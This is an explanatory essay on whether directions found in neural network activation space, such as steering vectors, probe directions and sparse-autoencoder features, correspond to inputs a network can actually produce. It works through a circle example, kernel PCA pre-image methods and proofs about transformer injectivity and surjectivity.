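# Do directions found in activation space correspond to any realizable input or concept?

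## What it means for a direction to be realizable

Interpretability research often describes a neural network's internal states in terms of directions. A direction is a vector in the network's activation space to which researchers attach a concept, such as the sentiment of a film review, the truth of a statement, or the refusal of a request. Researchers use directions to detect concepts, to change a model's behavior while it runs, and to break its internal states into parts that a person can read. A direction is realizable if it corresponds to something a real input can produce, or to a concept that plays a role in the network's own computation. No method of finding directions guarantees this. A vector can separate two sets of examples, or change what a model writes, and still be an artifact of the procedure that found it. Asking whether a direction is realizable involves several questions,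 which have different answers.

### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for a given input. A language model computes one at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that first encodes the token) and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

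It makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate of this vector means, because we could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Researchers instead look for directions, which may involve all the coordinates. They usually scale each direction to length one, since only where it points matters.

### The linear representation hypothesis

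Why should a concept have a direction at all? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, brought into wide use. On this view an input has many features, each present to some degree, and each feature has a direction of its own. The activation h is the sum of those directions, weighted by the degrees:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

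Here xᵢ is the degree to which feature i is present and Wᵢ is its direction. The features may depend on the input in very complicated ways; only the step from features to activation is linear. Empirical findings support the hypothesis, such as the old result that the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is near "queen". Network architecture also supports it, since layers consist mostly of linear operations and a neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

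A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, because the presence of one looks like the faint presence of others. A network can tolerate this interference if only a few features are present at a time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most k of m features are present at once, and a linear readout must recover each of them to within a fixed error, then on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and not many fewer will do. In such a space, an arbitrary direction overlaps slightly with many features, so some overlap with a concept is weak evidence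 that the direction corresponds to it.

How much of this is true of real models depends on which version of the hypothesis is meant. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, while the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a feature that fails the test was not one of the "some". They would therefore tie every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to detect black and white stones from its activations reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99 percent when the classifiers were trained to detect the current player's stones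 and the opponent's instead. Whether the board had a linear representation therefore depended on how the researchers defined the concept.

### Steering vectors, probe directions and dictionary features

A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to activations during a run in order to change the model's behavior. The commonest recipe is the difference of means,

v = (average h over inputs with the property) − (average h over inputs without it),

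and steering replaces h by h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, built one for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They took 290 multiple-choice questions, appended the corrigible answer to one copy of each and the other answer to a second copy, and averaged the differences between the two activations.

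A probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations. It computes the dot product w·h of its weight vector w and the activation h, usually adds a constant, and classifies the property as present when the total is high enough. The vector w is called the probe direction. For the same concept, w and v can point in quite different directions.

In both cases the researcher brings the concept along and the method returns a vector for it. Dictionary features come about the other way round. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …:

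h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector and each coefficient fᵢ is either zero or positive. An encoder computes the coefficients from h, and training rewards accurate rebuilding while it penalizes the use of many entries at once. The SAE that Mayne and colleagues worked with has 16,384 entries, of which 173 are active on average. A dictionary feature is one of these directions together with the rule for when it is active. No concept enters until somebody looks at the inputs on which a feature is active and gives it a name. The formula is more or less the linear representation hypothesis over again, so an SAE takes for granted that activations have this form and tries to recover the directions from the activations alone.

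### Only a state has a pre-image

A pre-image of an internal state is an input that the network maps exactly to that state, and an approximate pre-image is an input that it maps to a nearby state. A direction v has neither by itself, because it specifies a displacement without a starting point. A state such as h + αv, which adds a multiple of v to a starting state h, can have a pre-image.

Mayne and colleagues fed steering vectors for the language model Gemma 2 2B straight into an SAE, as if they were activations. The most active feature for the corrigibility vector scored 95.04, and the same feature scored 89.06 when the input was a vector of zeros. The second most active feature was also the same for both inputs, scoring 36.34 for the corrigibility vector and 35.94 for the zeros. The steering vector was so much shorter than a normal activation that the SAE's constants determined the result.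 Scaling it to a normal length did not help, because activations contain default components that are present whatever the text, and the subtraction that creates a steering vector cancels them.

They also suggest, without testing it, that a steering vector may have no single meaning apart from the activation it is added to. Adding the same vector might strengthen a feature in one context and, in another, weaken a feature that points the opposite way. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) give firmer evidence that position in activation space matters. When they scaled up a layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, an image classifier labelled it a cheetah, although the direction of the activation had not changed. They concluded that a direction keeps its meaning only within some range of activations, and that the directions view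 does not specify that range.

### An example on a circle

Take a network whose inputs are angles t and whose activations are the pairs (cos t, sin t). Every activation lies on a circle of radius one, and every point of the circle is the activation of some angle. Suppose a researcher wants to steer from 0° toward 90° and takes the difference of the two activations:

v = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

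Adding v to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which the input 90° produces. Adding half of v to (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), which no angle produces because it is inside the circle, about 0.71 from the center. Adding v to (0, 1) gives (−1, 2), which is far outside the circle, about 2.24 from the center.

The squared length of h + αv is 1 + 2α(h·v) + 2α², which equals one only when α is zero or α = −h·v = cos t − sin t. So from any given angle t, at most one nonzero strength leads to a reachable state. No nonzero strength works from 45°, and full strength (α = 1) works only from 0° and 270°. Since v is the same in every case, realizability must depend on the combination of starting point, direction and strength.

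One remedy is to let the vector vary with the starting point. On the unit circle, a quarter turn is (−1, 1) from 0° but (−1, −1) from 90°. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies this idea to image generators. Its method finds an activation's position along a learned curve, moves that position along the curve, and adds the resulting displacement to the activation. If the curve is straight, the displacement is αw for a fixed vector w, so ordinary steering is a special case.

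### Five questions

Discussions of whether a direction is "real" tend to run the following together.

1. Does some input produce the state h + αv exactly?
2. Is the state close to natural activations, the ones that ordinary inputs produce when nobody intervenes?
3. Do some inputs project strongly on the direction, so that its product with their activations is large?
4. Do those inputs share a concept?
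5. Does the network itself use the direction?

The strictest standard is exactness, which requires that some prompt produce exactly the steered state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steered states in transformers almost surely fail this standard. They leave open the question of closeness, or how near a prompt can come to producing a steered state.

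A direction that fails exactness may still have inputs that project strongly onto it. In the circle example, if v is scaled to length one, its dot product with the activations peaks at 135°, where it equals one, the maximum for any activation of length one. The activation at 135° therefore points exactly along v, even though no input produces the activation reached by adding half of v at 0°. However, some input always scores highest on any direction, even a random one, so a claim that an input projects strongly needs a standard of comparison.

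The inputs that score highest along a direction don't have to share a concept. Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron is a direction that runs along a coordinate axis. Many inputs activate this one, but no evident concept covers them all.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A representation has formed if a linear readout can recover the feature from the activation, and it is used if the rest of the network relies on it to compute the output. Suppose the layer after the circle reads only the first coordinate. A probe along (0, 1) would still recover sin t perfectly, but sin t would have no effect on the output.

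Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by intervening on its activations. In activation patching, they replace all or part of an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part to replace by fitting a rotation of the activation space such that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. But the patched states may not match, exactly or even closely, any state that an input produces. For example, if natural activations lie on the unit circle, patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is off the circle, although both coordinates came from natural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching can also produce points outside a filled disc,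 and extends the proof to every shape except a box whose sides run along the axes. An effect under patching therefore shows what the network does in the patched state, but not whether ordinary inputs ever produce that state.

### Two meanings of "off-manifold"

A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly of many dimensions, inside a larger space. Researchers call a steered state "off-manifold" in two easily confused senses.

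Mishra and colleagues use "manifold" to mean the set of states that prompts can reach, so a state is either in it or not. The name is loose, because prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary. One can therefore list the reachable states one by one, and Mishra and colleagues call everything between them holes. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses the word for the region where activations concentrate. An activation can be more or less far from that region, and the paper assumes that stronger steering moves it further away and that the model's abilities decay along the way. The region need not be one smooth surface. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes natural activations as sitting in separate basins, with later layers pulling a disturbed activation back into one.

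If the circle is restricted to whole-number angles, the two senses no longer apply to the same points. The point at 30.5° then has no exact pre-image, but it lies within 0.009 of the activation at 30°. Conversely, if ordinary inputs all fall between 0° and 90°, the activation at 270° has an exact pre-image but is far from any natural activation, as the activation for a prompt of random characters might be in a language model. The term "off-manifold" is better suited to points far from natural activations, and a point that merely lacks an exact pre-image is best described in those words.

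### The circle in a language model

Real models also contain circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. This is one of the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, at least if a feature has to be a single direction. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered between days on such a circle in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions like "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Steering in a straight line from one day to another moves the activations inside the circle, like the point (0.5, 0.5). Along that line, probability jumped between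 days that are not neighbors, and near the midpoint in some of their tasks, unrelated words became more likely than every correct candidate. When they steered along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order.

Seven points determine very little of a curve, so they don't establish that natural activations lie along it. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for inputs that land between the points. Mentioning a time of day moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Movement around the ring also seemed to have little effect on the model's output: pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02, while a push of equal size along a direction off the ring changed it by more than an hour. In excerpts from web text, the activations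 at first looked smeared around the ring, but most of the smear came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

So a state can lie on a smooth curve through natural activations even though no known input produces it. How far this applies to other concepts is unclear. There are only seven weekdays, so gaps between them are unsurprising, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet run the same tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as color.

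## Kernel PCA: directions that provably have no exact input

Gupta and colleagues had to search for sentences whose activations fall between those for two weekdays, because nobody can write down the set of activations that sentences produce. Kernel methods, an older family of techniques, also map inputs into a large space and look for informative directions there, but the set of points that inputs produce has a simple formula. For the most popular of these maps, a short proof shows that the directions match no input. Researchers have studied the consequences since the 1990s as the pre-image problem.

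### Feature maps and kernels

A feature map φ sends an input x to a vector φ(x) in another space, usually one with many more dimensions. For inputs made of two numbers, one such map is

φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²)

A linear method that works on φ(x) can detect patterns that are not linear in x, such as whether the two numbers have the same sign. The inner product of two mapped inputs is (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)², so we can compute it from the inputs without forming φ. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that gives the inner product φ(x)·φ(y). Since lengths, distances and angles can all be computed from inner products, an algorithm that needs only these quantities can run in the mapped space even when φ(x) has too many coordinates to write down.

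Even with this small map, some points in the feature space have no corresponding input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) map to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose sum is (1, 0, 1). No input maps to that sum, because x₁² and x₂² would both have to be 1 while x₁x₂ was 0. A pre-image, when it exists, may not be unique, because x and −x map to the same point.

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel. For inputs that are single numbers, and with its width set to one, it is

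k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2)

Here φ(x) is a function, a bell-shaped bump of height one centered on x, and the feature space consists of weighted sums of these bumps and the limits of such sums. The inner product of φ(x) with any function f in the space is f(x), which is called the reproducing property.

### Principal components as weighted sums

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. The first principal component is the unit vector along which the data have the largest variance, the next is the best unit vector at right angles to it, and so on. In 1996 Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*, carried this procedure over to feature space. Every component V that it finds is a weighted sum of the m mapped training points:

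V = α₁φ(x₁) + α₂φ(x₂) + … + αₘφ(xₘ)

V is a weighted sum of the mapped training points because any part of V at right angles to all of them would use up length without capturing variance. The weights αᵢ are an eigenvector of the table of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ), suitably scaled. In practice, one first subtracts the mean of the mapped points, which changes the weights, but V is still a weighted sum. Projecting a new input x on V also requires only the kernel: V·φ(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₘk(xₘ, x).

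A common use is to remove noise from images. One maps a noisy image to φ(x), keeps its projections on the leading components and drops the rest, in the hope that the noise was in the rest. What remains is a state

ψ = γ₁φ(x₁) + γ₂φ(x₂) + … + γₘφ(xₘ)

and to look at the cleaned image, someone has to find an input for ψ.

### Why no input matches

Under the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1, so every mapped input has length one. A weighted sum of mapped inputs with any other length therefore has no exact pre-image. Length alone doesn't rule out an exact pre-image for a sum rescaled to length one, or for a principal component, which has length one by construction.

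The stronger reason is that distinct mapped points are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only if every weight is zero. Suppose a₁φ(x₁) + … + aₙφ(xₙ) is zero as a function of t. Multiplying by exp(t²/2) turns each bump into a constant times exp(xᵢt). As t grows, the exponential with the largest xᵢ outgrows all the others together, so its weight must be zero. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms, so every weight is zero. For inputs with several coordinates, the argument works along any line onto which the points project to different positions.

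Now suppose some input z had φ(z) = aφ(0) + bφ(2), with a and b both nonzero. Moving φ(z) to the other side would give a weighted sum of distinct bumps that equals zero even though its weights are not all zero, which is impossible. Honeine and Richard (2011) state in their review, *Preimage Problem in Kernel-Based Machine Learning*, that a sum of Gaussians centered at different points is never a single Gaussian. So a principal component that combines more than one training point has no exact input, however it is scaled. Transformers need a different kind of proof because their prompts form a list instead of a continuum.

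Linear independence also means that, under a Gaussian kernel, a linear boundary can separate any finite data set, as the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* point out. Even if you split a thousand distinct images into two meaningless groups by tossing a coin, some direction in feature space separates the groups perfectly.

### Two points close together, and two far apart

If no exact input exists, the obvious substitute is the input whose image is nearest to ψ. The squared distance from φ(z) to ψ is

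1 + |ψ|² − 2ψ(z)

where |ψ| is the length of ψ and ψ(z) is its value at z. Only the last term depends on z, so the nearest input is the one at which the function ψ is highest. By the reproducing property, it is also the input that projects most strongly on ψ. Multiplying ψ by a positive number moves none of its peaks. Here, then, a bare direction does have a best approximate input, but only because all mapped inputs have the same length. Reversing the direction changes the answer, which is awkward for principal components because their sign is arbitrary.

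The vector ψ = ½φ(0) + ½φ(2) has squared length ½(1 + e⁻²), so its length is about 0.75 and no input maps to it exactly. The two bumps are close enough to merge into one hump that peaks at 1, so the best approximation is x = 1, and φ(1) is 0.60 from ψ. The images of the two training points, φ(0) and φ(2), are each 0.66 away.

With ψ = ½φ(0) + ½φ(4), the bumps stay separate, and ψ now has two equally good approximations, at about 0.001 and 3.999, each at a distance of 0.71. At the midpoint 2, between the peaks, the distance reaches a local maximum of 1.11, so a small step either way brings the image closer to ψ.

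Honeine and Richard call the pre-image problem ill-posed in Jacques Hadamard's sense. A problem is well-posed in that sense if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. The example with points 0 and 4 fails all three conditions. It has no exact solution, and the best approximation is neither unique nor stable. If the weights on 0 and 4 are 0.51 and 0.49, the best input is near 0, but if we swap the weights, it jumps to near 4.

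### Climbing to a peak

Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues (1998), in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces*, gave the standard method for finding a peak. At a peak of ψ the slope is zero, which for the Gaussian kernel means

γ₁k(z, x₁)(x₁ − z) + … + γₘk(z, xₘ)(xₘ − z) = 0

Solving for the z inside the brackets gives

z = [γ₁k(z, x₁)x₁ + … + γₘk(z, xₘ)xₘ] / [γ₁k(z, x₁) + … + γₘk(z, xₘ)]

Since z appears on both sides, Mika and colleagues solve the equation iteratively. They guess z, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and stop when the guesses no longer change. Each new guess is a weighted average of the training inputs, in which inputs near the previous guess count most. Some weights may be negative, which pushes the guess away from those inputs. The denominator equals ψ(z), so the procedure becomes unstable where ψ(z) is close to zero. When that happens, they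 restart it from another point.

For the points 0 and 2, the rule simplifies to z → 1 + tanh(z − 1). The guess always converges to 1, but slowly. Starting from 2, it is still 0.12 away after a hundred steps. For 0 and 4, the rule becomes z → 2 + 2 tanh(2(z − 2)). Starting from 2.01, the guess reaches 3.999 in six steps, and starting from 1.99, it reaches 0.001 just as quickly. The average of the training inputs, 2, is a natural first guess, but a guess of exactly 2 never moves, because the slope is zero at the bottom of a valley as well as at a peak.

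*Theoretical insights on the pre-image resolution in machine learning* (2024) identifies the rule as a majorize-minimize algorithm. At each step, it minimizes a simpler function that is never below the true error and equals it at the current guess. The error therefore never rises, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to reach the best input. The paper also connects the rule to mean shift, which finds the peaks of a density of data points.

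Mika and colleagues drew points from eleven clusters in ten dimensions and measured how far the denoised points lay from the true cluster centers. With tight clusters and a single component, the error of ordinary PCA was 2,058 times that of kernel PCA; when the clusters were four times as wide, the two errors were about equal. On noisy images of handwritten digits, with the best number of components for each method, the error of ordinary PCA was 1.6 times that of kernel PCA for Gaussian noise and 1.2 times for pixels flipped at random. But ordinary PCA reproduced clean digits better once it had more than about ten components. Given a particular 3, kernel PCA produced a more typical 3. This is to be expected, because its output is a weighted average of training images. For the same reason, a clean-looking output is poor evidence that ψ itself was close to a clean image.

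They also made pictures of the principal components themselves, using two methods. The first computed an approximate pre-image of the component. The second projected each image with a single lit pixel onto the component and used the projection as that pixel's brightness. In ordinary PCA, the two methods give the same picture. With a Gaussian kernel, the pictures may differ, and there is no more reason to treat one as the image that the direction represents than the other.

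### Locating an input by its distances

Kwok and Tsang (2004), in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, avoid iteration altogether. They treat the training inputs like satellites in a positioning system. The distance D from ψ to each mapped training point follows from kernel values alone. For two mapped inputs, distance D in feature space and distance d in input space obey a fixed relation, which for the kernel used here is

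D² = 2 − 2 exp(−d²/2), so that d² = −2 ln(1 − D²/2)

They convert each D to a d, keep the nearest training points (ten in their experiments), and use least squares to find the input whose distances to those points best match the d values.

This requires an invertible relation between D and d, which exists for the Gaussian kernel and for polynomial kernels of odd degree but not for every kernel. It also assumes that the wanted input lies in the span of the neighbors. The most questionable step is applying the relation to ψ, because the relation holds between mapped inputs and ψ is not a mapped input. For ½φ(0) + ½φ(2), the converted distances place the input 0.70 from both 0 and 2. No number is that close to both, because 0 and 2 are two units apart. Least squares gives 1, which also happens to be the nearest input. For the points 0 and 4, the contradiction is worse because the converted distances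 are both 0.76, and least squares gives 2, the bottom of the valley.

The distance method did well on real images. Kwok and Tsang obtained cleaner digits with it than with the fixed-point iteration, and with a polynomial kernel their version of the iteration failed to converge even after repeated restarts. Honeine and Richard denoised a different set of digits and also got unusable results from the iteration, after 10,000 steps and up to an hour of computing. The distance method produced realistic digits in five minutes. *KPCA denoising and the pre-image problem revisited* (Teixeira, Tomé and colleagues, 2007) combines the approaches by starting the iteration from an algebraic estimate. If that estimate is the least-squares one, the iteration would start at 2 for the points 0 and 4 and stay there, though real data are rarely so symmetrical.

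One of Kwok and Tsang's demonstrations closely resembles steering with a difference of means. They grouped digit images into clusters in feature space, drew a straight line from one cluster's center to another's, and computed approximate pre-images for points along the line. The images changed from one digit to the other more convincingly than in a plain cross-fade. But Kwok and Tsang caution that the pre-images of the centers, and of the points between them, may fall outside the data distribution.

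### Learning the way back

Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf (2003), in *Learning to Find Pre-Images*, object that the nearest-point criterion ignores what researchers usually know about how the inputs look. If the data are digits, the answer ought to look like a digit, even if some other image maps closer to ψ. The training data also provide examples of correct answers, because x is always a pre-image of φ(x). They therefore describe each mapped training point by its coordinates along the principal components, fit a regression that predicts the input from those coordinates, and apply the regression to ψ.

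This method needs no invertible relation between distances, and it extends to inputs that are not vectors of numbers, such as strings, whose characters can be predicted one at a time. But it assumes that a rule fitted on mapped inputs remains valid at states that are not mapped inputs, where the answer depends on choices unrelated to ψ. Suppose we fit the regression on 0 and 4 alone, with a Gaussian kernel of width one, no penalty term and no centering of the inputs. It predicts 2.28 for ½φ(0) + ½φ(4). If we first subtract the average input and add it back afterwards, it predicts 2.

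In their denoising test, the ranking of the methods depended on how success was measured. Ordinary PCA had the lowest mean squared error, at 13.8, compared with 29.2 for kernel PCA with the learned map and 31.6 for kernel PCA with a numerical search for the nearest point. But the images from ordinary PCA looked plainly the worst. Some of the kernel PCA images were sharp but showed the wrong digit.

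Neural networks later replaced the regression. *Deep Kernelized Autoencoders* (Kampffmeyer, Løkse and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to approximate the feature map and its inverse together. *Comparative Analysis in Pre-image Algorithms of Kernel PCA* (Czaja and Ji, 2026) uses generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and reports better reconstructions than the classical algorithms give. As a decoder learns more about what images look like, the realism of its output becomes weaker evidence about the state it started from.

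### A closed-form decoder

The simplest proposal is also the most recent. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, replace each mapped training point in the weighted sum by the training point itself:

γ₁φ(x₁) + … + γₘφ(xₘ) → γ₁x₁ + … + γₘxₘ

The justification comes from the reproducing property. For inputs that are single numbers, let π be the function π(x) = x. If π belongs to the feature space, its inner product with φ(x) is π(x) = x, so taking the inner product with π recovers the input from any mapped point. N'konzi and Klus apply the same operation to ψ. Inputs with several coordinates need one function per coordinate, each returning that coordinate.

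N'konzi and Klus require one of two conditions. Either the coordinate functions belong to the feature space, as they do for linear and polynomial kernels, or the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region and the kernel is universal, which means that functions in its space can approximate any continuous function on the region arbitrarily well. The Gaussian kernel is universal. In this second case, they define the inner product with π as a limit.

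With a linear kernel, where φ(x) is just x, the decoder is the same as that of ordinary PCA. The learned map of Bakır and colleagues lacks this property. N'konzi and Klus also prove, without assuming either condition, that no other decoder that is linear apart from a constant (the average input) has a smaller squared error on the training inputs. One can therefore regard their formula as a very simple regression, fitted like the learned map to inputs whose pre-images are known. The idea is closely related to the conformal map, an earlier method by Honeine and Richard that preserves inner products. If the penalty term in Honeine and Richard's formula is set to zero, the formula reduces to the same substitution.

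The decoder returns the exact pre-image whenever one exists. This guarantee rarely applies to the Gaussian kernel, because mapped inputs are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of mapped training points equals a mapped input only if that input is one of the training points and all the other weights are zero. When no exact pre-image exists, N'konzi and Klus bound the gap between their answer and the nearest-point answer by the remaining distance in feature space times the norm of the coordinate functions. That norm is finite if the kernel's function space contains the coordinate functions. The Gaussian kernel's space doesn't contain them, so the norm is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the gap.

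On two noisy nested circles, the new decoder preserved both, while the learned map moved points from one circle to the other. N'konzi and Klus then compared the methods on handwritten digits with five kernels. On clean digits with a Gaussian or polynomial kernel, the learned map's error was up to 43.6 percent lower, but most of this advantage disappeared as they added noise. With linear and cosine kernels, the learned map failed but the new decoder did not, and the decoder's error was up to 99.8 percent lower. With 4,000 training images, the decoder ran 845 times as fast as the learned map. It handles only vector inputs, not strings or graphs.

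For the state ψ = ½φ(0) + ½φ(4), the decoder returns the average input, ½·0 + ½·4 = 2. If the true input is equally likely to be 0 or 4, then 2 is the best guess by squared error, with an expected error of 4, against 8 for guessing either point. The decoder's output also changes smoothly with the weights, moving from 1.96 to 2.04 where the nearest input jumps from near 0 to near 4. But 2 is a bad answer by distance in feature space, because 0 and 4 both map closer to ψ. "The input for this direction" is therefore undefined until someone chooses a criterion, and reasonable criteria disagree most where a state is far from every mapped input.

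Getting an answer also doesn't show that an exact one exists. The substitution formula, the regression and the trained networks all return an answer for any weights. Bakır and colleagues discuss a formula that is exact for some polynomial kernels when a pre-image exists. It can still be applied when none exists, which is the usual case, so it usually does worse than the approximate methods. Mapping an answer forward again and measuring its distance from ψ shows whether it is exact, and takes only a few kernel values. For the points 0 and 4, the distance is 0.71 for the nearest input, 1.11 for the decoder's answer and 1.22 for an input of one million.

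## Proofs about which internal states a prompt can produce

The proof for the Gaussian kernel relied on a formula for the mapped inputs, and transformers have no comparable formula. Three recent proofs instead treat the model's parameters as variables and reason about all their possible values. They concern whether the map from inputs to states is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different states, and whether it is surjective, meaning that every point of activation space is the state of some input. One proof concludes that transformers can reach every state, and another that prompts almost never reach a steered state. Both conclusions are correct because the proofs allow different inputs.

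### Different prompts give different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a transformer gives any two different prompts different states at their last tokens, with probability one over the random parameters from which training starts.

Fix two prompts s and s′, write r(s; θ) for the last-token state of s under parameters θ, and define

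h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

The prompts collide exactly at the values of θ where h is zero. The proof shows that these values have measure zero, meaning they fill no volume in parameter space, just as a curve fills no area in a plane.

The proofs mainly use real-analyticity. A function is real-analytic if, around every point, it equals its Taylor series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are sums, products, compositions and quotients with nonzero denominators of real-analytic functions. A transformer is built from such functions: matrix products, the softmax in attention, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. So h is real-analytic in θ.

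A real-analytic function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. Suppose the zeros of such a function of one variable accumulate at some point. The function and all its derivatives must be zero there, so its Taylor series at that point is zero, and the function is zero nearby. Repeating the argument from neighboring points extends this to the whole line. If the function isn't zero everywhere, its zeros are therefore isolated points, which have total length zero. This can fail for functions that aren't analytic. The activation function ReLU, which returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise, is not analytic at zero, and it is zero on half the line but not everywhere.

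When h has several variables, we can pick a point where h is not zero and consider every straight line through it. On each line, h is an analytic function of one variable that is not zero everywhere, so its zeros there have total length zero. The lines together cover the whole space, so the zeros of h have zero volume.

The proof then needs one θ at which h is not zero. If the last tokens differ, θ can have zero weights in every block, so that each block passes on what it receives, and different embeddings for the two tokens. If the lengths differ, θ can again have zero weights in every block, with different position vectors for the two final positions. If the prompts differ only before the last token, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy information about the token there. These weights need not be ones that training would produce,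 because a single θ is enough to prove that h is not zero everywhere.

A random initialization from any distribution with a density therefore makes a given pair of prompts collide with probability zero. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero. Gradient descent preserves this result because each step is a real-analytic map from old parameters to new ones and is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero, so it can't map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. The theorem as stated covers full-batch and mini-batch gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, which also use past gradients to set each step.

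Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for collisions, counting two prompts as colliding if their states were less than one millionth apart. They found none among the about 5 billion pairs formed from 100,000 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

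The theorem depends on how a model encodes position. The formal model adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate the vectors that attention uses to compare positions, and add no position vector to the residual stream. In such a model, a one-token prompt and a prompt that repeats that token have the same last-token state, whatever the parameters, because every position starts with the same vector, attention averages identical vectors, and everything else acts on each position separately. A start marker in front of every prompt normally prevents this collision, because the marker's share of the attention changes with the number of tokens after it.

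### With free input vectors, every state is reachable

Injectivity doesn't determine how much of activation space the states cover. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that the states cover all of it if the inputs can be any vectors.

Their main theorem concerns blocks of the form

g(x) = x + f(N(x))

where N is layer normalization and f is any continuous function, such as attention or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the two main components of a transformer block. Engineers call this arrangement pre-layer normalization, and it is standard in current language models. Normalized vectors have bounded length, so f(N(x)) is never longer than some number M. To reach a target y, we need an x such that

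x = y − f(N(x))

The right-hand side has length at most M + |y|, so it maps a ball of slightly larger radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a ball into itself maps some point to itself, and that point is the x we need.

The function x + sin x illustrates the same idea in one dimension. It is continuous, and because sin x stays between −1 and 1, the sum goes to minus infinity and plus infinity as x does. It therefore takes every real value.

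The argument also works for a whole sequence of vectors at once, and a composition of surjective maps is surjective. The corollary for transformers therefore covers any number of GPT-style blocks, so it applies to the residual stream after every block. At each of these points, any sequence of n vectors is the state produced by some sequence of n input vectors. The corollary doesn't extend to the normalization that many models apply after the last block, because its output is bounded. It also doesn't extend to a model that runs on its own output. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if the first output vector becomes the next input, the second output must lie within a fixed distance of the first, because each block moves a vector by at most a fixed amount.

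Without the residual connection and the normalization, surjectivity can fail. Jiang and Haghtalab call a type of network almost always surjective if, for almost all parameters, it reaches almost all targets, where "almost all" means all except possibly a set of measure zero. Plain two-layer MLPs don't meet this definition. With ReLU, an output coordinate whose incoming weights are all positive can never fall below its constant term, and such parameters fill a region with positive volume. The same argument applies to GELU, which also has a minimum value. Softmax attention alone fails because each output is a weighted average, and for a sizable region of parameters, the weight on the second input shrinks faster than that input grows. For these parameters, the second output is bounded whenever the first is.

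A transformer's surjectivity depends very little on what the model has learned. If f is zero, the block returns its input and is still surjective. The fact that some continuous input produces a state is therefore no evidence that the state means anything.

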